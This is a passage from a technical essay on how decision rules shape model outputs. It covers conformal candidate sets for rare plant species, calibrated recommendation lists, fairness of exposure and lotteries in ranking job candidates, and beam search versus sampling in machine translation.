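| Blended thresholds, shorter sets | 3.95 | 90.5% | 78.5% | 15% |
| Blended thresholds, longer sets | 7.58 | 90.8% | 85.6% | 10% |
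| A threshold for each species | 780 | 91.2% | 97.6% | 0% |

Increasing the average set size by one species cut the number of poorly covered species from 421 to 180. There was less room for improvement on iNaturalist-2018, where the distribution is less skewed. The adjusted score raised the average coverage of species there from 84.9 to 87.5 per cent, and the average set grew from 10.9 to 11.3 species.

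The adjustment can also favour chosen species. Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to the 33 species in Pl@ntNet-300K that conservationists consider at risk. Coverage of those species rose, the candidate sets grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not visibly change.

Some species remain hard to identify even with candidate sets. *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub, has four pictures in the collection. In the test, neither the standard sets nor the adjusted ones ever included it. The sets with a threshold for each species did, along with about 783 other species.

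### Guarantees and training for rare species

The adjusted score raises the average coverage across species but doesn't guarantee a particular level. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) guarantees one by weighting the calibration photographs so that every species has the same total weight. If a species has 50 photographs, each gets a fiftieth of that species' weight. The threshold is the score below which enough of the total weight lies, with a small correction.

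One way to build the sets guarantees that they include the correct species 95 per cent of the time, averaged across species. For the 330 better-documented species of Pl@ntNet, this required sets of 4.4 species with the adjusted score, while a separate threshold for each species required sets of 263. The average guarantee is weaker because some species can fall far below 95 per cent if others make up for it.

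Species without calibration photographs are still an obstacle. The method has to treat their scores as infinite, which uses up part of the permitted error. In Ding and colleagues' full version of Pl@ntNet-300K, 105 of the 1,081 species (9.7 per cent) had no calibration photographs. With equal weights, these 105 would use up almost all of the 10 per cent error that a 90 per cent guarantee permits. The developer can give them less weight, but then the guarantee no longer counts all species equally.

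Octadion and colleagues try to predict the missing thresholds from the model itself. The final layer of an image classifier holds a vector for each category, as the final layer of a language model does for each word. Categories whose vectors lie close together are easy to confuse and so need looser thresholds. The researchers learned this relationship from categories with calibration data and applied it to the others. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they removed the calibration data of 300 categories. Their method raised coverage of the worst-covered of these by 5.8 percentage points without enlarging the average set. The gain was 1.9 points on Pl@ntNet-300K and zero on iNaturalist-2018. With fewer than about 35 test photographs per category, even thresholds chosen by looking at the test answers showed no improvement in the worst case, so for most rare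 plants nobody can yet measure whether such a method works.

These methods all take the model's probabilities as given, but those probabilities are part of the problem, as they were in the voter files. Kasa and colleagues trained a network on three photographs at a time, two of one species and one of another, to predict the species that appears twice. This discourages overconfidence about species with few pictures. Standard sets with a 90 per cent target then had an average coverage across species of 67.0 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent after ordinary training, and the average set grew only from 3.1 species to 3.4. Focal loss, a popular training method that puts more weight on hard examples, gave an average coverage of 53.3 per cent, lower than ordinary training.

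### Near ties and the inflated argmax

Conformal sets control how often the true answer is missing from the set. Choosing only the most likely label can also make the answer switch abruptly when two labels are nearly tied. The "inflated argmax" of Soloff and colleagues addresses this by listing every label that a small change in the probabilities could make the most likely by a clear margin.

The user chooses a tolerance ε. A label goes on the list if the model's probabilities lie within a distance ε of some set of numbers, one for each label, in which that label leads all others by at least ε/√2. Suppose two labels are far ahead of the rest and the runner-up trails the leader by d. To lead by ε/√2, the runner-up must gain d + ε/√2 on the leader. The shortest way is to raise its number and lower the leader's by the same amount, which covers a distance of (d + ε/√2)/√2. That distance is less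 than ε, and the runner-up goes on the list, exactly when d is less than ε/√2.

With ε at 0.05, the method lists both labels when their scores differ by less than about 3.5 percentage points, so it would list both of two faces with scores of 0.51 and 0.49. In the three-group example, however, B trails by ten points in every group and would never be listed. The inflated argmax prevents arbitrary choices between labels with nearly equal scores, but it does little to include an outcome that is always a clear second.

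Its guarantee concerns stability. Suppose someone deletes one training example at random and trains the model again. The guarantee limits the probability δ that the old and new lists have no label in common. It requires a technique called bagging, which trains many copies of the model on random subsets of the data and averages their probabilities. For subsets of half the data, with n training examples and L labels, the limit is:

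δ = (1 − 1/L) / (ε² × (n − 1))

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 training pictures of clothing in ten categories, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.6 per cent. The formula assumes an average over all possible subsets, but they used 1,000. With the ordinary top choice on the averaged probabilities, the least stable test picture changed its label in 96.6 per cent of the deletions. With the inflated argmax, no deletion gave any of the 10,000 test pictures a list that shared no label with its original one. The average list had 1.018 labels, and 88.6 per cent of pictures got a single, correct label, compared with 89.3 per cent under the ordinary top choice. Unlike conformal prediction, the method does not guarantee that the true label is on the list.

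### What people do with the sets

A botanist has to write down one species, so the value of a candidate set depends on how the botanist uses it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant either recognised objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, named the emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. One third got no help, one third saw the model's three most probable answers, and one third saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, and participants knew how often that was.

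People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given no help or people always given three answers. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for people given three answers. Conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated how uncertain the model was. They helped most when they contained a single answer, which suggests that much of the benefit came from cases where the set was just the top choice. They did not consistently make people faster.

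The model alone was more accurate than people with its help on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where its top choice was right 67.2 per cent of the time. On the object task, people with conformal sets did better than both the model and people without help, although they tended to do worse than unaided people on objects that the model recognised poorly.

In a second trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked 600 participants to identify a person's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or the emotion in a recorded voice. They compared participants' accuracy across groups of the people depicted, described or recorded, such as younger and older people in the photographs. In both occupation tasks, ordinary conformal sets helped participants more with some groups than with others. In another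 version, the researchers calibrated the sets separately for each group so that every group had the same coverage.

Equal coverage widened the gaps in all three tasks. The table shows how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer for the group that gained most, divided by the improvement for the group that gained least. A value of 1 means that both groups gained equally.

| Task | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
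|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | 1.01 | 1.28 |

The likely cause is that sets must be longer to reach the same coverage for groups that are harder to classify, and longer sets help people less. When photographs showed older people, participants given equal-coverage sets had slightly lower odds of being right than participants without help, though that difference could be due to chance. The gaps followed differences in set size much more closely than differences in coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore advise developers to equalise average set size, rather than coverage, across groups.

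That advice conflicts with the effort to cover rare plants, which makes some lists longer. The trials don't show that longer lists would fail for plant identification, because their participants answered from memory or a quick impression, whereas someone with a plant in hand can look up each candidate. But a rise in coverage from 52 to 75 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that people identify more plants correctly.

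### Does a set only pass on the choice?

Someone still has to choose from a set of candidates, and if they choose the most likely answer, the set may solve nothing. The three-group example shows when this happens. Suppose the system outputs "A or B" for the first group, "C or B" for the second and "D or B" for the third. These sets always contain the true outcome.

| What the reader of the set does | Right answers | Times B is chosen |
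|---|---|---|
| Takes the more likely of the two | 165 of 300 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 150 of 300 (on average) | 150 |
| Can tell the two apart | 300 of 300 | 135 |

The set helps only a reader with further information. A reader who knows nothing beyond the model's output can't do better than choosing the most likely answer, so B is still never chosen. Without the probabilities, a reader may not know which answer is more likely, since "A or B" looks the same at 55 to 45 as at 90 to 10. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the best use of a conformal set as "underdefined" for a reader without further information, because the theory guarantees coverage but does not prescribe a decision.

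Ding and colleagues simulated two extremes, an expert who always recognises the true species if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. With a separate threshold for each species, the expert does very well, but a guesser facing 780 names is almost always wrong. The sets adjusted for rarity worked reasonably well for both, and for mixtures of the two. They improved results for the worst-served species and slightly worsened them for the best-served. The simulation does not account for effort, so an expert who reads 780 descriptions counts as no worse off than one who reads three.

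Sets of candidate species work well for plant identification because the user has the plant. They can turn over a leaf, smell it or compare the flower with reference photographs, which the model can't do with one picture. Someone reading a voter file has no similar way to determine the race of a voter listed as "white or Black". A translation app that offers two versions of a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun is more like the plant case, because the user often knows whom the sentence is about.

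A set of candidate species can also improve the next model's training data when users know enough to choose among them. A user can't confirm a species that the app never lists. If the rare orchid is on the list and an experienced user picks it, the collection gains a correctly labelled picture of a species that may have had only four. Ding and colleagues expect that retraining on such pictures could raise the orchid's probability, making it more likely to be listed and identified again, but their experiments did not include retraining.

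## Recommendation lists and rankings of job candidates

A streaming service's home page also offers the user a set of films to choose from. Most recommender systems give every film a score, such as the probability that this user will play it, and fill each slot with the highest-scoring film that remains.

### A viewer with two interests

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If a system knows only each film's genre, any romance is a better guess than any action film, so a list of ten chosen only for accuracy contains ten romances. Sampling genres in proportion to the user's history would bring back the action films but lower the share of right guesses from 70 to 58 per cent.

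Differences in popularity within a genre are too small to put an action film on this user's list. Steck, who works at Netflix, found that in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, a genre's most popular film was about 2.1 times as probable as its tenth. This user is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so the tenth romance still ranks just above the top action film, and the list remains all romance. Households often share an account, so the lost interest in action may belong to a different person.

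Steck calls a list calibrated when its mix of categories matches the user's past mix, which here means seven romances and three action films. Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee a calibrated list, since the probabilities in the example are exact and the list they produce is still uncalibrated. A calibrated list also differs from the most varied one, which would have five films of each genre.

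### Measuring and repairing the mismatch

Steck measures how far a list strays from the user's history with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

C = the sum over genres g of p(g) × ln(p(g) / q(g))

Here p(g) is the genre's share of the user's history and q(g) its share of the list. Steck mixes 1 per cent of p into q, because a genre with no films in the list would otherwise make the measure infinite. For the 70/30 viewer, a list of ten gets these values:

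| Romances and action films in the list | Mismatch C |
|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.021 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.028 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.149 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.134 |

Removing the last action film raises the mismatch more than sevenfold, so the measure penalises erasing an interest far more heavily than underrepresenting it.

The repair leaves the model alone and reorders its output. It looks for the list that maximises

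(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' scores) − λ × C

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the mix matters. This resembles the compromise rule for voter files, with one user's slots as the batch and that user's history as the target. Comparing every possible list would take too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever film improves the total most. If only the mix counted, the 70/30 viewer's list would begin with a romance, an action film, two more romances and another action film. Building from the top keeps the first few slots balanced too, which matters because many users never scroll.

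Steck tested this on about ten million plays by 140,000 MovieLens users. Recall is the share of a user's held-back plays that appear in the list.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Mismatch, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Mismatch, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores only) | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.460 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

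With λ at 0.5, the mismatch in the first ten films falls by 60 per cent and recall by only 5 per cent. Raising λ to 0.99 cuts recall by more than half in the top ten, but by only a tenth in the top 50. Steck therefore suggests a low λ for the first slots and a higher one further down. Re-ranking also brought documentaries back to the lists of the worst-served tenth of users, where they had almost vanished although they made up about 3 per cent of what those users watched.

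A calibrated list can still limit people to their past choices, since it offers nothing from genres they have never tried. Steck proposes blending a little of every genre into the target.

### The best list as a flow problem

Building a list one film at a time can miss the best list. In 2023 Abdollahpouri and colleagues at Spotify treated choosing the list as a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard algorithms can solve exactly. Spotify Research's *Users' Interests are Multi-Faceted* (2023) gives the motivating example of a listener who likes pop, some jazz and some podcasts but might get a page of only pop.

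A simple version for the 70/30 viewer can be modeled as water flowing through a network of pipes. Ten units of water, one for each slot in the list, flow from a source to a drain. Each unit passes through one film's pipe and then the pipe for that film's genre. A film's pipe holds one unit, and using it adds a penalty that is smaller for films with higher scores. The romance pipe takes seven units without penalty and the action pipe takes three, but each extra unit adds a penalty. The best list contains the films used by the flow with the lowest total penalty.

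According to a survey by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), also titled *Calibrated Recommendations*, the flow method was, however, the slowest in a comparison of running times, and Spotify's engineers have judged it impractical for a home page with more than 600 million users. In *Fine-tuning for Inference-efficient Calibrated Recommendations*, Lesota, Bajko and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting the trained model so that no re-ranking is needed.

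### Live tests

Steck's test used only past data. A film counted as a success if the user had played it, so a good suggestion that nobody had made before counted as a failure. A live test avoids this by showing different lists to randomly chosen groups of users.

Spotify's listening data consist mostly of music, so a page that follows them leaves little room for podcasts. A mix based on a user's history is also fixed, although people's appetite for podcasts changes with the hour and the day. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed mix with a learned one. For each visit, a neural network uses the time, the device and the user's past listening to estimate, for each available mix, how likely the user is to stream something from the resulting page. The system uses the mix with the highest estimate, but 1.5 per cent of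 the time it tries another, usually one close to the user's history, to keep learning.

The control group got Steck's method with a target drawn from the previous 90 days. With the learned target, the rate at which displayed podcasts led to a stream rose by 36.6 per cent, the same rate for all content by 3.93 per cent and total listening time by 1.28 per cent. Both groups had calibrated lists, so the test measured the benefit of a better target, not of calibration itself. Spotify adopted the system in March 2025. The system still takes the top choice, but each choice is a whole page, which can hold both music and podcasts.

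Three live tests from 2026 point the same way:

- On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, *ConAlign* (2026) tried to recover interests that biased training had suppressed. Both retention and the variety of what users watched went up, and the number of daily users rose by 0.069 per cent, with a margin of 0.01 to 0.13.
- On the home page of the Chinese retailer JD.com, the re-ranking system in *DEGR* (2026) raised the click rate by 1.22 per cent with a constraint that favours variety and by 0.72 per cent without it.
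- Instagram lets users declare interests. When it changed how it chooses which of these to find videos for, the share of interests with a matching video that the user watched for at least three seconds rose by 8.34 per cent, according to *CLEAR* (2026).

Each of these systems differs from Steck's, and companies have little reason to publish failed tests. The Instagram figure measures attention to declared interests, not satisfaction with the whole feed.

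*Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed results from a test at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 that matched recommendation lists to each user's past taste for popular or obscure films. When ten films were re-ranked, the changes fell mostly at the end of the row, where few users looked, so the researchers re-ranked only the first five. They also had to redefine "popular", because with the usual definition, the top 20 per cent of films, fewer than 30 per cent of users saw any change.

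| Phase | Rule | Click rate, usual list | Click rate, new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top 5% of films count as popular | 24.87% | 25.18% |
| 2 | Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% | 18.12% |
| 3 | Less popular films inserted at random | 22.59% | 23.10% |

Only the third difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. Random films did at least as well as carefully scored ones, perhaps because users were curious about anything new or because the scores predicted their clicks poorly. In either case, the large losses of recall in offline tests probably overstate what users lose.

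This was the only field test that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found among 53 papers on calibrated lists, 88 per cent of which used only old data. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) found in a live news test that limited personalisation widened the range of content and reduced the dominance of popular stories.

### Five slots for tonight

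Calibration treats variety as a second goal that competes with accuracy. A small example shows that optimizing for accuracy alone can also produce variety, if we measure accuracy by what the user wants.

Suppose a service can recommend five films. The user wants horror tonight with probability 0.7 and comedy with probability 0.3. They like each film of the kind they want with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and like no films of the other kind.

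| Horror and comedy films | Expected number liked | Chance of liking at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.55 | 0.81 |
| 3 and 2 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.15 | 0.79 |

Each horror film adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the expected number of films liked, and each comedy adds 0.15, whatever else is on the list. A system that maximizes this number can choose each film separately, so it fills all five slots with horror.

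If the goal is instead to maximize the chance that the user likes at least one film, each film helps only if the user likes none of the others. The first horror film adds 0.35 to that chance, the second 0.175, the third 0.0875 and the fourth about 0.044. The first comedy adds 0.15 and the second 0.075. The five largest contributions come from three horror films and two comedies. The all-horror list has nothing the user would like on the 30 per cent of evenings when they want to laugh.

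Someone choosing a film for the evening can watch only one, so the second goal fits better. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and variety arises because the usual accuracy measures count every hit on a list, while people use only the best few. The Spotify system already uses the second goal, since its network learns to predict whether the user will stream anything at all from the page.

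Peng and colleagues also show that the ideal mix depends on how much the films of the wanted kind differ in value. For a user who will watch a fixed small number of films from a very long list, their theorem gives these shares for the 70/30 evening:

| How much the user enjoys films of the wanted kind | Horror's share of the best long list |
|---|---|
| Likes a film or doesn't, with the same chance for each | 50% |
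| Any level up to a maximum, all equally likely | 60% |
| No maximum, but great films become rarer at a steady rate (exponential) | 70% |
| A few films are worth vastly more than the rest (Pareto, with exponent 2) | 84% |

Steck's rule of matching the user's history is therefore the best answer under the third assumption. Under the first, which the five-slot example uses, the best list of 20 has 11 horror films and nine comedies, while a calibrated list would have 14 and six. When a few films are far better than the rest, one more horror film may be better than any already on the list, so the best list includes more horror.

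A list can even need more items of the kind the user is less likely to enjoy. If the user liked half of all horror films but only one comedy in five, about three quarters of a very long list should be comedies, because it takes more comedies than horror films to be fairly sure of including one the user likes. Peng and colleagues see the same pattern in supermarkets, which give ice cream more room than milk although shoppers are more likely to buy milk.

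The model assumes that the user wants exactly one kind of thing and that the system knows the probabilities. It also provides no benefit from variety when someone uses the entire list, such as an hour-long playlist. The best list then contains only one genre, such as horror or pop, unless the goal also accounts for boredom.

### Attention as a scarce good

Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a recruiter who can interview only a few people and may prefer a background that the hiring site cannot predict. A varied shortlist serves that recruiter better, but job candidates, unlike films, have their own interest in where they appear on it.

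Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, argue that a ranking system has duties to the people and things it ranks, because it divides attention among them. In their example, a site ranks six job applicants by the probability that an employer will find them suitable. Three men have 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Search engineers often assume that attention falls with position j as 1/log₂(j + 1), so the first place gets 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the last 0.36. The women's average score is 4 per cent lower than the men's, but their average attention is 45 per cent lower, 0.39 against 0.71.

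The cause is the same as in Twitter's cropping, where a face with a slightly higher score appeared in every preview. Sorting keeps only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are.

A randomised ranking can reflect how close the candidates' scores are by drawing a new order for each employer, with chosen probabilities. Singh and Joachims compute how often each candidate should appear in each position to make the ranking as useful as possible while attention meets a fairness rule. They then find a set of complete rankings that produces those frequencies. If the rule is that each group's attention should be proportional to its average score, the site could list the men first for 53 per cent of employers and the women first for the other 47 per cent. Because the scores were so close, the ranking loses only about 0.5 per cent of its usefulness, measured by weighting each applicant's score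 by the attention that the applicant gets.

One fixed order could hardly achieve this, since first place alone gets 30 per cent of the attention. Researchers therefore usually measure fairness over many rankings, as *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains. It also warns that each list of job candidates may need to be fair on its own, because a woman ranked last for the one job she wants gains nothing when another employer sees the women first. *ExCalibR* (Shivaswamy, 2023) applies averaging to genres, so that lists match a target mix in expectation but not necessarily each time.

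The method also depends on knowing how much attention each position brings. In *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, Heuss and Sarvi (2022) point out that items on a page affect one another, which makes attention hard to estimate for some rankings. They therefore draw only from rankings whose attention they can estimate, and in their tests this reduced neither usefulness nor fairness.

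### Lotteries near the cut-off

Randomised rankings distribute employers' attention among candidates, but that attention may not lead to an interview. Lotteries go further by allocating the good itself. Public schools and medical schools have used them to admit students, and hospitals have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that many decisions now based on a machine's scores should also use lotteries.

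Their first argument comes from the philosopher John Broome. When several people have a claim to something that only one can have, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, which can be done by giving each person a proportionate chance of getting it. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51 per cent chance of surviving with it and the other 49. Giving it to the first patient because of that two-point difference treats the second as if they had no claim. A weighted lottery would give them 51 and 49 per cent chances of getting the kidney.

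The second argument is that the same people can lose repeatedly. If several employers rank applicants by the same scores, the same people lose at all of them. Jain and colleagues report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. Past losses can also lower future scores. For example, poor access to medical treatment can reduce a patient's life expectancy, and with it the patient's priority for the next treatment.

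The scores used to rank people are uncertain. Models with similar overall accuracy often disagree about particular people, and adding or removing one person in the training data can change someone else's result. In a well-known set of American census records, 95 per cent of people have the same recorded features as some people above the income line that the models try to predict and some below it.

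The philosopher Brad Hooker argued against Broome that a weighted lottery would sometimes be very unfair because it would let a very weak claim beat a very strong one. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and propose a partial lottery. With 100 applicants and 20 interviews, the ten highest scorers would get interviews outright, and the next 20 would enter a draw for the remaining ten places.

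If three employers use the same scores to rank 100 applicants and each interviews the top 20, the same 80 people get no interview anywhere. If each employer instead runs its own partial lottery, the people ranked 11th to 30th each have roughly a one in two chance of an interview at each employer, and about one in eight of them misses out on all three. The expected number with no interview falls from 80 to about 72, although the employers hold just as many interviews.

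### Lost accuracy, arbitrariness and accountability

A lottery sometimes passes over the person with the higher score. Jain and colleagues measured the resulting loss by the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices. In simulations with a quarter of applicants selected, a partial lottery that lowered this share by 2 per cent reduced the number of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 per cent when there were more than two decision-makers. The loss grows faster than the amount of randomness and is larger when places are scarcer.

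They also used Swiss records to decide who should get help finding a job, choosing the people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 per cent of those chosen did stay unemployed that long. Drawing lots for half the places among people near the cut-off lowered that rate by 0.8 per cent.

A lottery lowered the success rate less when it was held among people on whom models disagreed. The researchers trained 11 models on random halves of the data. People whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place. Those whom only some models ranked there entered a lottery, and their odds rose with the number of models that did so. For one type of model, the lottery allocated 32 per cent of the places and lowered the success rate only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. A lottery of the same size among people near the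 cut-off lowered it to 63.7 per cent.

These losses look small, but in kidney allocation even a fraction of a per cent means deaths. Jain and colleagues reply that part of the apparent loss falls within the model's uncertainty, and that anyone who thinks a qualified person deserves a chance can count that chance as a benefit. This argument is stronger for interviews than for organs, where survival may outweigh any benefit from the chance. The Swiss test also measured the accuracy of unemployment predictions, not whether the help worked, so it can't show how much benefit a lottery would lose.

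A person who loses a lottery gets no reason related to them, but neither does a person who loses by 0.01 because a developer happened to train one model and not another, and that person loses at every employer that uses the model. A lottery at least makes the role of chance visible and doesn't always reject the same people. It still leaves sharp drops between neighboring ranks. In the example with 20 interviews, the chance of an interview falls by about 50 percentage points after rank 10 and again after rank 30, instead of falling from certainty to zero after rank 20. Odds based on the agreement among many models fall more gradually.

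It is harder to hold an employer accountable for a random draw than for a decision based on scores, a problem Jain and colleagues do not discuss. A rejected applicant can challenge a score by asking what went into it and whether someone else with the same score would have got the same result. With a draw, the applicant can't tell from a single result whether the odds were as stated, or whether a manager reran the program until a preferred name came up. An employer could address this by publishing the odds beforehand, having an outsider run the draw, and keeping a record that lets an auditor repeat it. Even an honest draw does not correct biased scores, because members of a group that the model underrates enter the draw with lower odds, or not at all.

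Jain and colleagues also limit the proposal to scarce goods that people compete for. They would not randomise criminal verdicts, because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts, and acquitting one person does not prevent the acquittal of another.

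## Pronouns and word choice in machine translation

A translation program usually outputs one sentence, even when two would be correct. Turkish, for example, uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she". Google Translate used to turn "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". In *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, Kuczmarski (2018) explained that the program gave only one translation per query and so reproduced the biases in the translated texts it had learned from.

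As with the voters' race labels, a pronoun that is always the less likely choice disappears from the output. But a translation system builds a sentence in many steps, and it can search for the most probable sentence in more than one way.

### Greedy decoding, beam search, sampling and temperature

A neural translation model writes from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words written so far, and a decision rule picks one. (Real models use pieces of words, but whole words make simpler examples.) The sentence ends when the rule picks a stop marker. The probability of a complete sentence is the product of the probabilities of the choices made at each step.

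Suppose a model translates the German greeting "Guten Tag" in two steps, leaving out the stop marker:

| Translation | Probability of first word | Probability of second word | Probability of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good day | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Good afternoon | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Good morning | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Hello there | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Hello again | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

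Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step, picks "Good" and then "day", giving a sentence with a probability of 0.24. It misses "Hello there", which has a probability of 0.36, because "Hello" was less likely than "Good" as the first word.

Beam search with a beam of two keeps both "Good" and "Hello", compares all five continuations and outputs "Hello there". It can still miss the most probable sentence if the beginning of that sentence drops out of the beam early.

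The single most likely translation can also leave out a common word choice. Translations that begin with "Good" have a total probability of 60 per cent, but beam search never produces one because that probability is split among three wordings.

With sampling, about 24 of every 100 translations would be "Good day" and 36 "Hello there". A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the probability of "Good" as the first word rises from 60 to 69 per cent, and at 0.2 to 88 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

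### "She" in translations from German

German pronouns mark gender, so a model translating from German usually has a clue about which English pronoun to use. But "sie" is ambiguous, since it can mean "she", "they" or, in polite address, "you". In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested whether searching for the most probable sentence reduces the number of female pronouns in the output.

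They measured recall, the share of a word's occurrences in human translations that the model's translations reproduce. Recall was 0.35 for "she" and 0.33 for "her" with sampling, but only 0.04 and 0.02 with beam search. Beam search also replaced "she" and "her" with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and it never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

The gap between 0.35 and 0.04 mixes the effect of the decision rule with the effect of stopping training early, which is a serious weakness of this comparison. Beam search normally produces much better translations than sampling, and Roberts and colleagues wanted to compare the two at equal quality. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. To bring beam search down to sampling's 16.2 points, they trained its model for only a third of one pass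 through the training data, while the sampling model was fully trained. The experiments on image labels showed that a barely trained network gives minority answers too little probability.

Roberts and colleagues also ran fully trained models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and with beams of up to ten. In translations from German and French into English, lower temperatures and beam search raised the share of male pronouns, which were more common in the training data. In translations from English into German, they instead raised the share of "sie" ("she"), which appears more often in German text than "er" ("he") because it also means "they" and "you".

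The reversal is good evidence about the mechanism, since search favoured whichever pronoun was more frequent. It doesn't mean that the German translations referred to more women, because the count included every "sie", whatever its meaning. The comparison under full training measured shares of pronouns, not recall, so it remains unclear how many instances of "she" the decision rule loses by itself.

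Beam search also distorted other features of the output. Word frequencies in translations sampled at a temperature of 1 were about as close to those in human translations as two sets of human translations were to each other. Beam search's word frequencies were further from the human ones, and it copied source sentences into its output more often than such copies appeared in the training data. A simple classifier could tell beam-search translations from human ones more than 60 per cent of the time, but could not tell sampled translations from human ones. A stronger classifier could detect both, but was less accurate on the sampled ones.

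However, sampling made the translations score much lower. The fully trained model scored 16.2 BLEU with sampling and 14 points more with search. Sampling did far less harm in the three-group example because that involved one draw per case, whereas a sentence needs a draw for every word. If unsuitable words have a total probability of only 2 per cent at each step, a sentence of 25 words has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one. Part of the loss is less serious than it looks, since BLEU scores also fall when a correct translation uses different words from the reference.

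### A most probable sentence that almost never occurs

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, asked whether the faults of translation models come from the models' probabilities or from the search for the most probable sentence. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. They compared samples, beam-search output and human translations on 6,000 held-out sentence pairs per language.

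The samples matched the human translations fairly well in length, word frequencies and which words appeared together. Beam search output differed from the human translations on nearly all of these measures, and its sentences were usually too short. So the models had learned the statistics of human translation reasonably well, but the decision rule discarded some of them.

Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On average, these covered 16 to 58 per cent of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On test sentences from other sources, the average fell to 7 to 9 per cent for German and below 1 per cent for Nepali and Sinhala. For some sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

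Because the probability is spread so thinly, even the most probable sentence can be rare. The beam-search translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for 54 to 92 per cent of the held-out sentences, but for only 5 to 8 per cent of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that the true mode, the most probable translation, is often an empty sentence. Each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long sentences have tiny probabilities. A good translation of 20 words, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty sentence is more probable. When Eikema and Aziz sampled translations, they got empty ones for between 3 and 33 per cent of sentences, but on average only about 1.2 times in 1,000 draws.

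Developers avoid the problem by deliberately limiting the search. They keep the beam small and add a bonus for longer sentences, because translations get worse as a wider beam comes closer to finding the model's single most likely output, an effect researchers call the beam search curse. The most likely translation may be useless, whereas the top choice in the voter files was at least the best guess about one person.

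### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz recommended an older rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which outputs the sentence that is on average most similar to all the translations the model considers possible. The score of a candidate h is:

score(h) = the sum over possible translations y of p(y) × similarity(y, h)

Suppose a model considers three translations of "Die Sitzung fällt aus", which means that a meeting has been cancelled. The similarity between two translations is the share of the four word positions where both have the same word.

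| Candidate | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The session drops out | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The meeting is cancelled | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| The meeting is off | 0.25 | 0.61 |

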